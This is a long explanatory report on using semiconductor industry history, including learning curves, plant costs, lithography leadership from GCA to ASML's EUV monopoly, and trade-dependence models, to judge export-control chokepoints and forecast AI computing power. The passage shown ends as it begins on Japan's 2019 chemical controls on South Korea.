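# Using semiconductor history to judge chip chokepoints and forecast AI compute

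## How chips are made and what their history is used to judge

A semiconductor chip, or integrated circuit, is a small piece of silicon carrying millions or billions of transistors, the tiny switches a computer uses to calculate and store data. Worldwide chip sales passed half a trillion dollars in 2022, according to *Mapping the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS. Making a chip takes four to six months and more than 500 stages, and no country can perform every stage for all the kinds of chip a modern economy needs. Some suppliers are the only ones in the world that can do their work.

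Analysts use the history of the semiconductor industry to judge how long control over a scarce chip technology gives a government leverage, meaning the harm it can do, or threaten, by cutting off another country's supply. They also use it to forecast how much computing power will be available for AI. Both judgments depend on how chips are made and who can make them.

### From a design to a data center

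An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Its thousands of small cores work in parallel on a few operations, mainly multiplying large tables of numbers, which *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026) lists among the most frequent operations in AI work. One example is Nvidia's Rubin, which was ramping up to full production in 2026.

Nvidia, a "fabless" company, designs Rubin and has other firms manufacture it. Nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand, so its engineers use electronic design automation software. Many design firms also license ready-made blocks of circuitry. According to CSIS, three firms (Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens's Mentor Graphics) held about 70% of the market for design software in 2021. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is, puts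 the top three at 74%. Google, AMD and Amazon all have their own accelerators, but Akimitsu attributes about 86% of supply to one firm.

The finished design goes to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. The foundry makes the chips on silicon wafers, polished discs that are 300 millimetres across for the most advanced chips. More than 20 major firms supplied wafers in 1990, but CSIS reports that five firms had roughly 95% of the market by 2020.

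The next step is lithography, which prints circuit patterns onto silicon with light. The foundry coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, and a lithography machine projects one layer of the circuit onto it. Other machines then etch the pattern into the material underneath and deposit new material on top, and the cycle repeats for each layer. Light of a shorter wavelength prints finer lines. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* points out that the older deep ultraviolet machines still print most of the layers on every advanced chip. The Dutch company ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon are the three makers of the older kinds of lithography machine. The finest layers need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML makes EUV machines, and it shipped 48 of them in 2025.

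EUV is the clearest example of a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that buyers need and very few suppliers can perform. But EUV also depends on its own supply chain. ASML's *Strategic report* for 2025 reports 5,100 suppliers, and some parts in its machines come from a single source, so a government outside the Netherlands may also be able to restrict the supply of EUV machines. Etching and deposition machines come from a somewhat larger group of companies. According to Akimitsu, the top five equipment makers account for 70% of sales.

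Each generation of chip manufacturing is called a process node and is named after a length in nanometres (billionths of a metre). Each new node has smaller transistors. The length once described a real feature of the transistor but is now closer to a product name. Nvidia's Rubin accelerators use a 3-nanometre process, while the previous two generations used variants of a 5-nanometre process. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest foundry, estimates that a factory for 3-nanometre chips costs more than $20 billion.

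How many firms can run such a factory? TSMC and Samsung both make leading-edge chips for outside customers, and Intel is trying to expand its own foundry business, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). In practice TSMC does most of the work, but published figures for its dominance vary a good deal, and the differences matter for anyone judging leverage:

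| Figure | What it measures | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 72.5% | TSMC's share of foundry revenue, old and new nodes together, second quarter of 2026 | Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026) |
| about 90% | TSMC's share of advanced-node production | Epoch AI, a research group |
| 92% | Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic production, from a 2021 source | Akimitsu |

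The revenue figure covers a market in which Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Because these shares count revenue from every kind of chip, they make SMIC look nearly equal to Samsung. A company that needs a 3-nanometre accelerator cannot switch to a foundry that makes only older chips, so the narrower market is the relevant one for judging leverage. The 92% figure covers a narrow enough market, but it is old and describes a country, whereas the other two figures describe a company.

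A processor also needs memory. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips mounted close enough to the accelerator to exchange data with it very quickly. Each Rubin has 288 gigabytes of HBM and can move 19.2 terabytes a second, according to Nvidia's published specifications. At 16-bit precision, the chip can do about 200 calculations in the time it takes to fetch one byte, so the processor must wait for data if a program does not reuse what it has fetched. The three companies that make HBM are SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States. Nvidia names the same three as its memory suppliers in its sustainability report for fiscal 2026.

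Advanced packaging joins the processor to its memory. Today's leading accelerators use a method called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), in which TSMC sets the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. Akimitsu puts TSMC's share of CoWoS at 90%. Packaging was the main limit on accelerator production from late 2024 to early 2025, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) shows, and the shortage moved to HBM when TSMC expanded its packaging capacity.

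Epoch AI estimates that, for accelerators shipped in 2025, the foundry made the processor about 16 weeks before shipment and packaging took place about 8 weeks before shipment. A cut in wafer supply would therefore take about four months to affect deliveries, and longer if the buyer held stock.

The last stages have more suppliers. Contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the products. Nvidia's standard Rubin rack holds 72 accelerators, and the company estimates that a data center drawing 100 megawatts can run about 40,000 accelerators.

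Computing power is usually measured in FLOP/s, or floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition or multiplication of numbers that may have a fractional part. Chips work faster on less precise numbers, so two chips can be compared only on the same number format. A single Rubin performs 4 quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 17.5 quadrillion on 8-bit ones. For 4-bit numbers Nvidia advertises 50 quadrillion, 12.5 times the 16-bit figure, but this assumes the chip can skip some of the work. To avoid some of this difficulty, forecasters often state computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

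### Judging leverage and forecasting compute

Governments use chokepoints mainly through export controls, which ban the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or require a license for it. The target country then looks for another seller or tries to make its own version. Either response eventually weakens the chokepoint, and analysts try to estimate how long that will take.

In *Jointly Deterring Beijing through Semiconductors*, written soon after the United States restricted chip technology sales to China in October 2022, Pottinger uses the Cold War as a model for chip controls. In 1949 Congress gave President Truman the unusual power to restrict technology exports in peacetime. Washington soon drew its allies into a joint system, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), whose seventeen members agreed not to sell sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc. Pottinger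 proposes a similar system for chips and argues that conditions are favourable because companies in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan and a few other friendly countries hold the critical technologies.

Pottinger also concedes that export controls "tend to delay, rather than deny". On this account, their main weakness is what analysts call foreign availability, meaning that a supplier outside the control sells a comparable product. The case for a control therefore depends on how long the delay lasts, and "delay" alone could mean two years or fifteen. Two years might cover only one generation of chips, whereas fifteen would justify much greater losses in sales and more strain on alliances.

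Forecasting AI compute also requires a number, in this case a growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If that continued for four years, the computing power sold each quarter would be 39 times as large, compared with 16 times at 2-fold a year. In 2023 the rate was roughly 6-fold, which over four years would have meant a factor of nearly 1,300. A forecast that extended the 2023 rate would already be far too high. Small disagreements about the growth rate lead to very large ones about the amount of computing power, and recent data alone cannot show which rate will last.

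Researchers use history both to judge chip chokepoints and to forecast AI compute because they mostly can't run experiments. They can't embargo a random half of the world's countries and compare them with the rest, or rerun the 1990s with different transistor physics. They can use several decades of dated records. Governments published lists of banned exports, and researchers can look up when the target country began making those goods itself. In 2014, China's government set a goal of meeting 70% of the country's chip demand from domestic production by 2025, which is specific enough to check. Companies and industry bodies published forecasts with specific years and quantities.

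Policy analysts commonly learn from past cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that economics, law, political science and public health all compare cases to find lessons that apply elsewhere, and it does the same with the tobacco and oil industries. It sensibly warns readers not to infer that AI companies share those industries' motives or will follow their path. Analysts can also go wrong earlier, when they choose which cases to study.

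### Choosing past cases

Public failures are easier to remember than quiet successes. An embargo that collapsed in scandal leaves hearings and books, while one that kept a country ten years behind in a dull category of machine tool leaves very little. Forecasts that look foolish are also easier to remember, because people enjoy repeating them.

Selective memory can distort an estimate substantially. In an invented example, an industry made 20 forecasts and 5 failed badly, a failure rate of 25%. If people remember four of the five failures but only three of the fifteen successes, the failure rate among the cases they remember is four out of seven, or 57%. That is more than twice the true rate, even though every remembered case is real. Successes can also be overrepresented, since officials who ran an embargo have reasons to publicise what it achieved.

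Analysts can avoid this problem by setting the rule for including cases before looking at how they turned out. For example, they might include every forecast in successive editions of one industry roadmap, or every item that left a control list between two dates. They should also choose the start and end dates in advance, because the period can change the result. Epoch AI finds that computing speed per dollar of AI chips has risen 49% a year since 2023, but it was nearly flat until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled, so an analyst who looked at only one of those periods could report either stagnation or rapid growth.

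Even a fair selection leaves too few cases to give a reliable percentage. If four of five embargoes failed within ten years, the standard 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 28% to over 99%. Even that range is too narrow, because it assumes the five cases are independent. Western controls on computers, machine tools and chipmaking equipment in the Cold War all went through CoCom, with much the same members and the same targets, so they provide less evidence than three independent embargoes would.

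A handful of episodes can't provide a reliable base rate, but it can show how a control broke down, such as through smuggling or a rival supplier. An analyst can then check whether a control could fail the same way today. A single episode can also disprove a generalization. For example, one embargo that held for decades refutes the idea that embargoes always leak within a few years.

The most relevant analogy might also shift faster than researchers can study it, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of work that draws on nuclear history for lessons about AI. To take a small example from chips, a historical study chosen to match the packaging shortage of late 2024 would probably have appeared after the shortage had moved to memory.

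To judge leverage, an analyst first asks why a production step has few suppliers, because the reason affects how quickly rivals can appear. The analyst then examines whether a dominant supplier gives its government leverage, how long past embargoes held, and where governments set the performance level above which a computer needs an export licence. The controls on China since 2018 and the record of national self-sufficiency targets add more recent evidence. To forecast AI compute, an analyst starts with a trend and its error range. One such trend is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The analyst then checks the physics behind the trend, looks for the next bottleneck, and separates compute growth that comes from higher spending from growth that comes from cheaper hardware. Both tasks end with checking how closely the past cases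 resemble AI computing in 2026.

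## Explaining why a production step has few suppliers

A step in chip production may have few suppliers because newcomers lack practice, because customers do not spend enough to support more plants, or because the product grew out of decades of joint work between companies. Often all three apply to some degree. To separate them, an analyst can ask what a newcomer with plenty of money would still lack. If it lacks only a plant, a government can pay for one, which can be running in a few years. If it lacks practice, it will have to sell at a loss while it gains experience. A lack of partners is harder to fix, because the newcomer may need parts and know-how that nobody will sell.

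### Experience and the learning curve

In many industries, unit costs fall as a company produces more, which economists call learning by doing. In chipmaking, most of the gain comes from yield, the share of finished chips that work. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of a new chip's early output can be faulty, and that the failure rate can later drop below 10%. Processing a wafer costs about the same whatever the yield, so raising yield from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of a working chip to about a ninth.

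The usual formula for the learning curve is

C(Q) = C1 × Q^(−b)

Here Q is the number of units the company has made so far, C1 is the cost of the first unit, and b sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of Q multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b). At a learning rate of 20%, that factor is 0.8 and b is about 0.32. A rival that has made one eighth as many units as the leader is three doublings behind, so its unit cost is 1/0.8³, or about 1.95 times the leader's.

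A gap like this shrinks even if the rival never outproduces the leader. Suppose the leader has made eight years' worth of output and the rival has made one, and both make the same amount each year from then on. Seven years later the leader has made fifteen years' worth and the rival eight, and the rival's costs are only 22% higher than the leader's.

The formula also assumes that a company learns only from its own production. Irwin and Klenow tested this on DRAM, the chips used as a computer's main memory. They had quarterly shipments for 32 firms and seven chip generations from 1974 to 1992, but no cost data. They inferred costs from prices and market shares, using a model in which firms compete by choosing how much to produce. The learning rate averaged 20% and ranged from 10% to 27% across chip types. Policy papers of the time usually quoted 28%, which came from average prices in the 1960s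 and early 1970s.

They also found large spillovers, where firms gained from each other's experience. Each chip a firm made lowered its costs about three times as much as a chip made by another firm. Firms learned as much from foreign firms as from domestic ones, and Japanese firms learned no faster than others.

Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2024), in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, estimated the same effects for foundries from 17,089 survey responses by chip buyers between 2004 and 2019. In their February 2026 revision, the learning rate is 22%, and a foundry gains about seven times as much from its own output as from a foreign foundry's. Spillovers of this size change the earlier example considerably. The table applies both sets of estimates to a market with two makers, where the leader has made eight times as many units as its rival.

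| Assumption | Rival's unit cost relative to the leader's |
|---|---|
| 20% learning, no spillovers | 1.95 |
| 20% learning, with the memory-chip spillovers of Irwin and Klenow | about 1.3 |
| 22% learning, with the foundry spillovers of Goldberg and colleagues | about 1.6 |

The foundry estimate depends heavily on how the model treats latecomers. Without spillovers, the same data give a learning rate of only 4%. Chinese foundries entered the 90-nanometre node at a lower price than Taiwanese and Japanese foundries had, and their prices then fell slowly. In the model, the low starting price comes from knowledge picked up from earlier producers. Early subsidies could produce the same pattern, and Goldberg and colleagues say they cannot rule this out. They also stress that companies can choose to withhold knowledge, in which case a latecomer would be closer to the first row of the table.

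In memory chips, a lead gained through production experience mostly did not carry over to the next product. Irwin and Klenow found only weak carry-over, and in just two of the seven generations they studied, so rivals could start each new generation on fairly equal terms. Goldberg and colleagues find that foundries do benefit from their experience with other nodes, which is consistent with TSMC's long-held lead.

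Other research suggests caution about applying the 20% figure mechanically. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, a later DRAM study, finds smaller learning effects after accounting for the several products each firm makes. According to *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, yields improve because engineers deliberately work on them, and some of the knowledge is lost when a process moves to another plant. A company that simply runs more wafers may therefore learn less than the formula predicts.

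A cost gap of 30% to 95% is serious for a private firm and well above ordinary subsidies. Goldberg and colleagues found unexplained cost advantages over Taiwan averaging between 4% and 7%, which they interpret as subsidies. Still, a determined government could cover the larger gap for some years, and the gap would shrink as its companies produced more. Learning by doing can therefore explain why a leader stays ahead for a generation or two, but it doesn't explain well why a supplier has had no rival for over a decade.

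### Plants that the market cannot pay for

A leading-edge plant costs roughly $20 billion, which its owner has to recover before newer plants take the best customers. If the owner has five years, the plant must earn $4 billion a year above its running costs. If a wafer sells for $18,000 and costs $8,000 in materials, labour and power, each one contributes $10,000, and the plant breaks even at 400,000 wafers a year. If customers worldwide want 1.5 million such wafers a year, three plants can break even, but adding a fourth would leave at least one owner losing money.

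Now suppose a plant for the next node costs $28 billion and nothing else changes. Break-even rises to 560,000 wafers, and the market supports only two plants. The prices and volumes are invented, and the example leaves out interest and the cost of developing the process. A company pays that development cost once per node however many plants it builds, which gives a company with several plants a further advantage.

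*The Globalized Industry*, an unsigned history, puts the cost of a 2-nanometre plant at $28 billion and that of a 130-nanometre plant in 2002 at $2 billion, which implies growth of about 12% a year. *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* found a similar rate, with the cost of a leading-edge plant rising 11% a year over 25 years, or 13% with process development included. At 11%, the cost doubles in nearly seven years, rather than the four that chipmakers jokingly cite. Chip sales grew only 5% a year between 1996 and 2016.

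Costs rose 13% a year while sales grew 5%, and companies made up the difference by taking over the customers of those that quit. The number of manufacturers with a leading-edge plant fell from 25 in 2002–03 to four in 2014–16: Intel, TSMC, Samsung and GlobalFoundries. If the manufacturers had split the market evenly, their average share would have risen from 4% to 25%, or 14% a year. Together with the growth in sales, that was enough to cover the rising costs. Intel could not benefit from this because it already had a dominant share, and the ratio of its fixed to its variable costs rose from 60% to over 100% in a decade.

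GlobalFoundries then gave up too. By 2023 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make logic chips below 10 nanometres at commercial scale, according to the Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023).

This process must end once only one company is left. *The Decline of Computers* projected that the leading edge would have room for only one manufacturer sometime between 2026 and 2032. The projection was a warning that the trends had to change, and one of them has. It assumed moderate growth in chip sales, but AI has since brought in customers who will pay far more for the newest chips. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* argues that AI gave chipmakers a new reason to keep shrinking transistors after the old one had weakened. In 2026, three companies are still trying to compete at the leading edge. An analyst who projects the number of suppliers from plant costs alone will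 get it wrong if demand jumps.

High plant costs can also keep the number of suppliers low while the leader changes. Intel once had a three-year lead in manufacturing but lost it at its 10-nanometre node, partly because it did not adopt EUV, according to SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries*. TSMC later manufactured some of Intel's own designs. Leading-edge manufacturing stayed just as concentrated, but the dominant company was now in Taiwan, which matters to a government that hopes to use the chokepoint.

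Memory chip production also consolidated, from the 32 firms in Irwin and Klenow's study to three large DRAM makers. *The Globalized Industry* lists these as Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, the same companies that make HBM. Siebert and Zulehner cite research on other industries in which early entrants were much more likely to survive this kind of shake-out. Yet none of the three remaining large DRAM makers is Japanese, even though Japanese chipmakers had at least 90% of the market for 256-kilobit DRAM in the 1980s.

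A government with enough money could cover the cost of a plant, but the plant would still need customers, and the historical record suggests that money has not been enough to build a chip industry. Goldberg and colleagues found no country outside the United States that had built one without substantial foreign technology.

### Lithography's changing leaders

Lithography is the best case study of how suppliers become hard to replace, because its leaders have changed several times and the dates are fairly clear. The earliest machines pressed a mask carrying the circuit pattern against the wafer, which damaged both. In 1973 the American company Perkin-Elmer introduced the Micralign, which used mirrors to project the pattern without contact. Industry veterans recall on SemiWiki that Cobilt, the leader until then, tried to build its own projection machine and failed. Applied Materials bought Cobilt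 in 1981.

The next machines were steppers, which print one small area of the wafer at a time through a lens that shrinks the image. The pattern on the mask can therefore be five or ten times larger than the printed circuit, which makes it easier to produce accurately. According to *Determinants of Microlithography Industry Leadership* (Chuma and Aoshima, 2003), the American company GCA had 90% of the stepper market in 1980. Nikon released its first stepper that year and became the largest seller in Japan in 1983 and in the world by 1990. Canon released its first in 1984, and together the two Japanese companies held 70–75% of the market until about 1995.

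GCA lost to Nikon and Canon, which sold the same basic kind of machine. Both were strong in optics and precision machinery, and their main customers, the Japanese chipmakers, were taking over the memory market. GCA's 90% share gave it very little protection once the fastest-growing customers had a good supplier nearby.

Former Philips employees set up ASML in the Netherlands in 1984. It lost money for years and had less than 10% of the market in 1990. Chuma and Aoshima's figures show how quickly that changed:

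| Year | Nikon | Canon | ASML |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 45% | 29% | 14% |
| 1998 | 44% | 23% | 23% |
| 2000 | 36% | 21% | 30% |
| First half of 2002 | 31% | 20% | 45% |

Part of the last jump came from ASML's purchase of an American competitor, Silicon Valley Group Lithography, which would have raised its 2000 share to 37%. Measured by machines shipped, Nikon led for longer. Silicon Semiconductor's *Can Nikon or Canon Ever Catch ASML in the Lithography Market?* puts Nikon at 41.6% of units in 2001 and ASML at 22.4%, with ASML at 57% by 2011. Unit counts treat cheap and advanced machines equally, so they can be slow to show a change at the leading edge.

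Chuma and Aoshima interviewed engineers and managers at all three companies in 2000 and 2001 to find out why the Japanese companies lost ground. All three took about nine months from order to finished machine, and even ASML spent weeks adjusting each machine after assembly. The interviews therefore did not support the popular explanation, which was that ASML's machines were quicker to build because it bought most of its major parts from suppliers and designed the machines as separate modules.

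The companies did differ in how they worked with outsiders. As chip features shrank towards the physical limits of the light, the result came to depend on the mask, the light-sensitive coating (called resist) and the chipmaker's own process as much as on the machine. ASML developed its machines alongside mask makers, resist makers and chipmakers at IMEC, a research institute in Belgium. One IMEC project in 1999 brought together five resist makers and five chipmakers, among others, around an ASML machine. Nikon and Canon had no such meeting place and learned from their customers one at a time. A Canon executive recalled that until a few years earlier, lithography companies had known almost nothing about what happened inside a Japanese chipmaker's clean room.

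Better collaboration is a plausible explanation for ASML's rise over Nikon, but the evidence comes from interviews held after most of the shift had happened. Nikon's best customers, the Japanese chipmakers, were also losing ground in the 1990s, much as American memory makers had in the 1980s. Both times, the leading lithography company from the same country lost its position too. We can't tell from the interviews how much of ASML's rise came from better collaboration and how much from having more successful customers.

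### How EUV became a monopoly

EUV machines are the strongest case of joint development. American researchers began experimenting in 1981 with the underlying technique, which uses soft X-rays to form images. *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey, 2024) describes how little interest there was at first. When Hiroo Kinoshita of the Japanese telephone company NTT presented an early image in 1986, the audience did not seem to believe him. The same year, a reviewer for the US government rejected a proposal from Bell Laboratories, arguing that nobody would ever need to print 100-nanometre features on a chip.

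Customers paid for much of EUV's development. Intel put $200 million into EUV research in 1992. In 1997 it persuaded competing chipmakers to join it in a company called EUV LLC, which hired US national laboratories to do the work. SPIE's *Hiroo Kinoshita* says that Intel's chief executive, Andy Grove, pounded the table in anger at the cost before agreeing. According to ASML's *Making EUV*, ASML started its own programme in 1997, formed a European consortium with the German lens maker Zeiss in 1998 and joined forces with EUV LLC in 1999. Japan had a separate programme. ASML, a Dutch company, ended up selling a technology first developed largely in American laboratories with American money.

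ASML shipped a prototype EUV machine in 2010 and the first machines described as ready for production in 2013. The first products with EUV-made chips went on sale in 2019, six years late by that description. IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems* (2020) points out that the whole effort took over 20 years from the start of systematic investment in 1997. In the meantime, chipmakers kept using the older deep ultraviolet machines and exposed the same layer several times to get finer lines. SEMI's *Lithography Trends* (2017) describes how they extended this method to below 10 nanometres because EUV was not ready.

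Long delays are common in lithography. Semiconductor Digest's *Technology interdependence and the evolution of semiconductor lithography* compared how long each generation of machine took to win most of the market. An early generation that needed few changes to related technologies took one year. Projection machines and the first steppers took four years each, and the next type of stepper took six. The first deep ultraviolet machines took 12 years because they needed a new light source, lens material, mask and resist. Their sales took off only after chemists had solved the main problems with the resist. On this account, the related technology that takes longest to develop determines how soon a new machine is widely adopted. Some approaches never entered mainstream production, such as X-ray lithography, which went on sale in 1978 but failed mainly because nobody could make suitable masks.

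EUV needed even more new parts. The machine produces its light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin a second. Air and glass both absorb that light, so the machine uses mirrors in a vacuum. ASML itself reportedly makes only about 15% of the machine. Zeiss makes the mirrors, and Trumpf, also a German company, supplies lasers. A newcomer with all of ASML's drawings would still need companies able to make these parts, along with masks and resist that work with the machine.

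Some of these partners have few other customers. Zeiss once also sold lithography lenses to GCA and Hitachi, and it became exclusive to ASML only after both had left the market. When a company quits, its suppliers can become more closely tied to the companies that remain, which makes it harder for new companies to enter.

ASML had also taken a large lead in the most advanced deep ultraviolet machines before EUV was in use. These immersion machines put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer. *A single lithography ecosystem*, a forum post by user nl compiled from company reports, lists 76 sold by ASML in 2014 and 10 by Nikon. ASML therefore had far more income from advanced machines to spend on EUV than Nikon did.

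The value of the monopoly depends on how well the older method, deep ultraviolet patterning, can substitute for EUV. According to Works in Progress' *The World's Most Complex Machine*, one EUV exposure at 7 nanometres can replace three or four rounds of deep ultraviolet patterning. A chipmaker without EUV therefore pays more but can still produce at that size. The OECD treats EUV as required at 5 nanometres and below. Chinese chipmakers, which cannot buy EUV machines, are testing whether they can make such chips without them.

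### How long dominance lasted

Writers who doubt the value of chokepoints argue that technological leads in the semiconductor industry are short. The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024) reports that semiconductor managers see more than one way to reach most technical goals and that ASML's own executives consider technological leadership short-lived. The history of lithography partly supports this view, at least until about 2002.

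| Leader | Period in the lead | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perkin-Elmer, projection machines | about 1977 to the early 1980s | roughly 5 years | Steppers |
| GCA, steppers | 1980 or earlier to 1990 at the latest | at most 10 years after 1980 | Nikon's competing steppers |
| Nikon, all lithography | 1990 or earlier to about 2002 | at least 12 years | ASML |
| ASML, all lithography | about 2002 to 2026 | 24 years so far | – |
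| ASML, EUV in volume production | 2019 to 2026 | 7 years so far | – |

Dividing all the years of leadership by the number of times a leader lost its place gives a better estimate of how long dominance lasts than averaging the three completed periods. That average is about nine years, which is too short because it leaves out the longest period, which has not ended. With ASML's 24 years included (and EUV left out, since it overlaps with them), there are 51 years of leadership and three losses, or 17 years per loss. If every leader had the same chance of losing its place each year, the 95% confidence interval for this estimate would run from about 7 years to more than 80.

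So the average is nearly useless for predicting when ASML will lose its position, but the individual cases are more informative. GCA's fall shows that even a company with a 90% share can soon lose its lead, though a lead in this industry can also last well over a decade, as ASML's has for 24 years. A leader can fall without a new kind of machine appearing, since GCA lost to Nikon when both sold steppers.

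Most of the cases in the table were also weaker than a chokepoint. Nikon led with less than half the market, and a chipmaker that could not buy from Nikon could go to Canon. Only GCA in 1980 and ASML in EUV came close to being the sole source of a machine that chipmakers needed, and only GCA's lead has ended. GCA's rivals could build a competing stepper within a few years using skills they already had in cameras and precision machinery. A rival to ASML would have to repeat much of a programme that took from 1997 to 2019 with the support of the leading chipmakers. It would know that EUV works and which approaches failed, but it would probably have to do without Zeiss.

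## Judging whether a dominant supplier gives a government leverage

ASML's monopoly on EUV machines lets the Dutch government stop a sale. The leverage this gives depends on what the buyer would lose, and market share is a poor measure of that loss. A single company's share can understate the loss when other suppliers are in the same country. In 1995, Nikon's customers could turn to Canon, but both companies were Japanese, so a chipmaker that fell out with the Japanese government could have lost access to suppliers with 74% of the market at once.

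Market share can also exaggerate leverage. In *Rethinking Export Controls*, Dallas warns that American policymakers risk relying on "mirage" chokepoints when they infer coercive power from market share. Dallas argues that a high share of a chip input gives power only if the input is part of a simple production chain and the target needs the final product. A target that can redesign the product, or reach the same goal another way, loses much less. For example, ASML has 100% of EUV sales, but chipmakers can do without EUV much more easily at 7 nanometres than at 5.

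### Dependence, hubs and jurisdiction

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, trace the economics of trade dependence to a 1945 book by the economist Albert Hirschman. Hirschman thought it dangerous for a small country to do too much of its trade with one great power, and proposed an index to measure how concentrated a country's trade is. The modern version squares each partner's share of trade and adds the results. A country that buys 90% of its imports from one partner and 10% from another scores 0.82, while one that buys equally from four partners scores 0.25.

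The index doesn't measure how easily a buyer could switch suppliers. A country that gets 90% of its T-shirts from one partner has the same score as one that gets 90% of its lithography machines from that partner. *International Power* (2025) gives more weight to sectors where buyers find it hard to switch. It also accounts for retaliation, so a government has less leverage over a country that could hurt it in return.

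Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look at whole networks instead of pairs of trading partners. Networks of payments or data tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers connect to whoever already has the most connections. A government that has authority over a hub, and the domestic laws and institutions to give it orders, can watch what passes through it or cut others off, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. In their case studies, the United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative that carries messages between banks, when they agreed with each other. With the internet, the United States could collect information but had no institutions for making companies cut other countries off.

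Farrell and Newman tested their theory on finance and the internet, and had only anecdotal evidence for supply chains. They also doubt that it applies to ordinary commodities with many suppliers. EUV machines fit the theory better than most goods, but authority over them is divided. The United States cannot simply order ASML, a Dutch company, to stop selling them, and has to put pressure on either the company or the Dutch government.

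*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses the choice between pressing firms and pressing their government as its opening example. In the paper's model, small firms are easier to coerce one at a time, because no firm considers how giving in weakens the alternative technology that the others rely on. Pressing a government gives up that advantage, but it lets the coercing country threaten one industry to change what another does. The argument for targeting governments fits ASML better than the argument for targeting firms, because ASML is a single large company and the Netherlands has many other industries that Washington could threaten.

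### Putting a number on the loss

Suppose a buyer gets an input from several suppliers whose products are partial substitutes. Let s be the share of its spending that goes to the suppliers it is about to lose. In the standard trade model, losing them multiplies the cost of the input by

(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily the buyer can switch between suppliers. At σ = 5, a 1% rise in one supplier's price relative to another's reduces the buyer's purchases from the first supplier by about 5% relative to purchases from the second.

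The formula follows from how the model averages prices. Each supplier contributes to a sum in proportion to its share of spending, and the average price is that sum raised to the power −1/(σ − 1). Removing suppliers with a combined share s leaves a fraction 1 − s of the sum.

| Share of spending lost | Rise in cost at σ = 5 | Rise in cost at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 26% | 150% |
| 80% | 50% | 400% |
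| 90% | 78% | 900% |
| 99% | 216% | 9,900% |

Leverage rises steeply as the dominant supplier's share approaches 100%, so even a modest alternative reduces it sharply. If other suppliers grow from 10% of the market to 40%, the threatened cost increase falls by two thirds at σ = 5 and by five sixths at σ = 2.

Clayton and colleagues apply this to finance, where the United States and its allies often supply more than 80% or 90% of what a country imports. They use an elasticity of about 1.78 for financial services, which means that losing 90% of supply multiplies the cost by 19, and losing 80% multiplies it by 8. They conclude that a rival with only a tenth of the market would let a small or medium-sized country resist much of the pressure without becoming dependent on the rival instead.

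The formula covers only foreign suppliers, and domestic production reduces the loss. Clayton and colleagues assume that domestic and foreign versions are half as substitutable as two foreign versions. Under that assumption, with σ = 5, a country that makes half of what it uses and loses 90% of its foreign supply faces a rise of about 26% instead of 78%. China can reduce its losses this way for older chips, but it has no domestic supplier of EUV machines.

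The weak point of the calculation is the elasticity, σ, which Clayton and colleagues call notoriously difficult to estimate. At a 90% share, lowering σ from 5 to 2 raises the result from 78% to 900%, so an analyst who knows the exact share but has to guess σ can say little about the result. Their main value for goods, 6, describes trade in general and does not suit a lithography machine that has no close substitute.

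The formula also assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as the buyer wants at today's prices. A chemical company with 10% of the market cannot fill everyone's orders next month. Clayton and colleagues say their estimates describe the medium run, after buyers have had time to adjust, so the harm in the first months could be much larger than estimated. Over a longer period the formula overstates the harm, because it leaves out companies that enter the market in response to the cutoff.

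Even a correct estimate of the loss from a cutoff gives only an upper limit on what the threat can achieve. A country that would lose $1 billion has no economic reason to accept a demand that would cost it $2 billion.

### Japan's controls on South Korea

On July 1, 2019, Japan announced tighter controls on three chemicals that South Korean companies used to make chips and displays. Hydrogen fluoride etches and cleans wafers, photoresist is the light-sensitive coating for lithography, and fluorinated polyimide goes into flexible displays. Japan's trade ministry said South Korea had handled sensitive goods improperly. News reports described the controls as retaliation for South Korean court rulings on forced labour during the Second World War.

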